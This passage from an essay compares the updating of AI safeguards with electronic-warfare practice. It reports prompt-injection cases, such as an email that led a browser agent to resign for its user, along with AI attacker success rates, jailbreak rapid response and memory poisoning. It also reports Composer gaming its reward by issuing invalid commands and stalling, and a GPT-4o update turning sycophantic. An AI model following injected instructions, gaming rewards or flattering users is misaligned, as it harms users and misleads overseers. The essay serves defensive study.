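4. Engineers train a new version of the agent on the attacks that work, and improve monitoring and other safeguards.

In one successful attack, an email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead. By December 2025 every Atlas user had a version trained against newly found attacks. OpenAI didn't give attack success rates from before and after the update or say how long each cycle of finding attacks and retraining took. It described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aimed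 to make attacks harder and more expensive.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) later provided figures. GPT-Red is an attacker that trained alongside a group of defender models. It earned rewards for breaking them, and they earned rewards for resisting while still completing their tasks. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and used earlier versions of it on each production model since GPT-5.3.

| Measurement | Result |
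|---|---|
| Scenarios in which attackers broke GPT-5.1 | 84% for GPT-Red, 13% for human testers |
| Success of one newly discovered type of attack | Over 95% on GPT-5.1, under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Failures on OpenAI's hardest test of direct attacks | Six times fewer than its best model four months earlier |
| GPT-Red's direct attacks that work on GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% |

These are large gains, but the last figure measures resistance to an attacker that had helped train the model. OpenAI tested on new scenarios, which rules out simple memorisation, but the model may still have learned patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, as a jammer can learn the quirks of a simulator. A browser agent also faces more danger from attacks that arrive through tools and outside content than from direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these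 indirect attacks succeeded more often.

GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy, then used the attacks that worked there against the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. An outside attacker who could build a good enough copy might do the same.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June 2026 that outside researchers had got past the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Atlas. OpenAI then scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August and moved its browser agent into ChatGPT and Codex. For its newer GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI repeats jailbreaks from earlier testing periods as regression tests and runs new rounds with its latest AI attackers. EW testers likewise need both fixed recordings and opponents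 that react.

### Closing a gap within a day

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through and studied how well a defence could recover after seeing a few. They ran six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each protected by a classifier that screened incoming messages. For each kind, they took one successful example and had another model write up to 1,000 imitations with different harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on the imitations and harmless messages.

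Retraining cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. The classifier's refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly. The average success rate after retraining was 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with all of them.

However, the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker studied the retrained classifier and looked for a new way past it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the technique might exploit it. Adaptive attackers beat most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so a 15-fold reduction might not last long. The method also requires the developer to recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens.

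Later work moved this idea towards production. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) showed that one widely used guardrail, a fixed classifier, caught 50% of one kind of unfamiliar attack, 20% of another and 12% of a third. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor has updated semi-automatically since April 2026.

When Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat, they spend about two hours preparing a description and at least 30 examples. AI agents then spend five hours generating training data and three hours checking it, and retraining the guardrail takes another six. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs a second round of training. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand.

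A new version is deployed only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The score falls if the guardrail misses attacks or blocks harmless messages. If the new version scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates fresh data. After two failures, people take over. Each version starts from the same base model, so going back to an earlier version removes a bad update completely.

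In two months, 15 new threats appeared and the system closed 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language for which the AI agents wrote poor training data. Sangfor's staff used to handle three or four threats a month, a rate that would have left at least seven of the 15 unhandled.

As with PACER WARE, the measured time leaves out much of the detection, because the 16 hours start when staff begin confirming a threat that someone has already noticed. Software helps by flagging groups of conversations unlike the training data, but it ignores groups smaller than 30, so an attacker who used a new trick only 20 times might never trigger it.

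The release rule has a gap too, because it compares each version only with the previous one. A loss of 4 points in every round would pass each time and add up to 24 points after six rounds. This didn't happen. The score on the first threat was 96.7 when Sangfor closed it and 96.2 five rounds later.

### New weights every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trains Composer on customers' reactions. They first used the method on Tab, the editor's code-completion model, and found it highly effective.

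Cursor can release several new versions of its model a day because each training cycle takes about five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live trial. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced these gains.

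Composer learned to exploit weaknesses in how Cursor measured success, even though no opponent was attacking it. At first the developers threw away examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

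Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. This is convincing for faults that users notice, but less so for a subtle security flaw in code that runs well. A hostile user could also give misleading reactions on purpose. If one reaction in 1,000 were false, an overall success rate would change by at most 0.1 percentage points. But an attacker might supply half of all the reactions on a rarely used programming library, where their influence could be large.

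Frequent releases also make small losses more dangerous. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 a week. If each were 0.1 points worse than the last, a drop most tests couldn't detect, the product would lose 3.4 points in a week. Comparing each new version with one from a month earlier would reveal the decline.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic without any attacker's involvement. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the update.

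| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the launch | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update | Approval is a poor measure of sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

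The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the trial meant to catch training mistakes. EW testers have the same problem when a computer model and a range simulator contain the same intelligence error.

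OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing written instructions the model receives. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults. OpenAI took roughly three days to notice the problem and less than two to fix it.

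At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests, let behaviour problems block a launch even when other measurements look good, and sometimes offer volunteers an early trial.

### Instructions that stay in an agent's memory

Prompt injection can last much longer if the agent saves the hostile instruction to memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoryDojo* with 155 sequences of tasks, such as handling email, banking and travel. They usually added one hostile instruction to something the agent read during the first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The instruction could affect later tasks only through the agent's memory.

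They compared five memory systems. In some runs an AI first rewrote the instruction to suit the memory system, using feedback from practice runs. In others, the agent began with about 50 harmless past conversations in its memory. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task.

| Memory system | Basic instruction | Rewritten instruction | Long harmless history |
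|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because those runs were longer and mixed several kinds of task. But when Yang and colleagues ran the same mixture without the history, the instruction affected a larger share of later tasks in all five systems. With the history, the systems seem to sometimes retrieve harmless memories instead of the hostile one.

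Letta's results show how misleading a test with an empty memory can be. The rewritten instruction affected 46% of its later tasks when it had no history, the highest share of the five, but none in 124 runs when it had one. The true rate with a history could still be about 2% of runs, or higher because the runs reused the same 31 sequences. Testers should therefore use memories like those of long-standing customers as well as empty ones.

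Ordinary performance tests could easily miss such an attack, because in the runs with a long history the agents completed their normal tasks about as well as before. There is also a trade-off between usefulness and safety. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found Hermes much easier to poison than OpenClaw, and attributed the difference to how freely Hermes writes and recalls memories. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, found that false memories could lie dormant and then change an assistant's behaviour in later conversations.

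### Comparing AI products with electronic warfare

| | Electronic warfare | Civilian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access for practice | Each side rarely gets the other's equipment | Developers have full access to their product, and the public can use it too |
| Number of opponents | A few armed forces | Potentially thousands of people or more |
| Secrecy | Both sides hide signals and techniques | The product is public, though some safeguards are secret |
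| Speed of updates | Days to months to reach every aircraft | About a day to reach every user |
| Feedback | The opponent's visible reactions | Often complete logs, but few reliable labels |
| Cost of failure | Possibly an aircraft and its crew | Usually small, occasionally severe |

AI products are arguably easier to keep current, first because developers can test them against realistic attacks. A simulated radar may differ from the real one in unknown ways, but a test injection uses the same text an attacker would. Developers can also see inside their own products. The attacker OpenAI uses for testing learns from reasoning records that outsiders can't see, and OpenAI has let British government testers switch off individual safeguards to examine the rest.

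Repairs are also faster, because an AI company can change the model on its own servers without waiting for hundreds of squadrons to load a file. If a new threat appears every four days and each response takes 20 hours, the earlier calculation of update times suggests that a guardrail would be current about 80% of the time. Many failures also do little enough harm that developers can learn from them. Unlike an air force, which can't rely on enemy radar crews to report gaps in an aircraft's library, AI companies can get help from some of the people who find failures by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks.

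The main argument that AI is harder to keep current is that it faces more attacks. A radar crew might get only 30 attempts during an aircraft's pass. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users made 30 attempts a week, that would be 150,000 attempts. At a failure rate of 0.05%, about 75 would still succeed, and one person can post a working method for others to copy.

Attackers also have more freedom in what they can send, because language has no limit comparable to the physics that constrains a radar's signals. This makes it much harder to decide which inputs a test should cover. Developers also can't easily copy the EW practice of holding a mode in reserve, because a safeguard has to be running to protect customers, and attackers can probe it once it is.

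Feedback remains a problem even with complete logs. A log may show that an agent sent an email, but not whether the user wanted it sent. When an attack works through memory, the harmful action may come weeks after the agent read the hostile text. Fast central updates can also spread mistakes. A wing commander can decline a doubtful mission data file, but most ChatGPT users couldn't decline the GPT-4o update.

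The harm each failure does probably matters most. Suppose a jailbreak works 100 times an hour for 20 hours before the developer blocks it. The developer can tolerate 2,000 successes that each produce an insult, but if even one gives somebody usable instructions for a weapon, the fix came too late. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction and warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer could do serious harm.

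AI developers have an easier job than EW users when failures are minor and visible, because they can repair their products quickly, but a harder job when they must prevent even the first successful attack, because so many people can keep trying.

### EW practices that AI developers could use

Separating data from the program only partly helps AI developers. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within hours, well before it could restore the old weights. But one new sentence in a prompt might alter the answer to any question, while adding one radar to a library has limited effects. A language model also processes its instructions and outside content as the same kind of text, which makes prompt injection possible. A separate guardrail is closer to mission data. Updating it can change which messages get through but not how the model responds to those that do, so testers have fewer tests to repeat.

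Ranking changes by risk also helps, as long as developers don't use size to measure risk. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and concluded afterwards that "There’s no such thing as a 'small' launch". It would be better to rank changes by what they could affect, how many people would receive them at once and whether the harm could be undone. A new reward signal would then rank above a large batch of new guardrail examples. Safeguards for the most dangerous abilities have to be ready before release. OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against cyber abuse with each launch since February 2026.

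AI companies could also rehearse emergency updates, much as the Air Force does in its SERENE BYTE exercises. A small team could plant a harmless jailbreak without telling the people on duty, then time how long they took to notice it, fix it and check the fix. The exercise should cover the whole product, because infrastructure bugs can also act as jailbreaks, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers that block jailbreaks.

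A company whose agents keep memories should rehearse removing hostile instructions from them too. Yang and colleagues found that such instructions spread into new or rewritten memories in all five systems, so deleting the original entry may not be enough. The company would need a record of which memories came from which source, much like the update log a learning jammer needs for rollback.

Holding tests in reserve may be the easiest practice to adopt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommends regular attacks by human testers. Sangfor's researchers have published nine test sets, but a high score on them will mean less once developers start training on them. A company with an AI attacker like GPT-Red could also build a second one by a different method and keep it out of training, as EW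 testers can do with a simulator.
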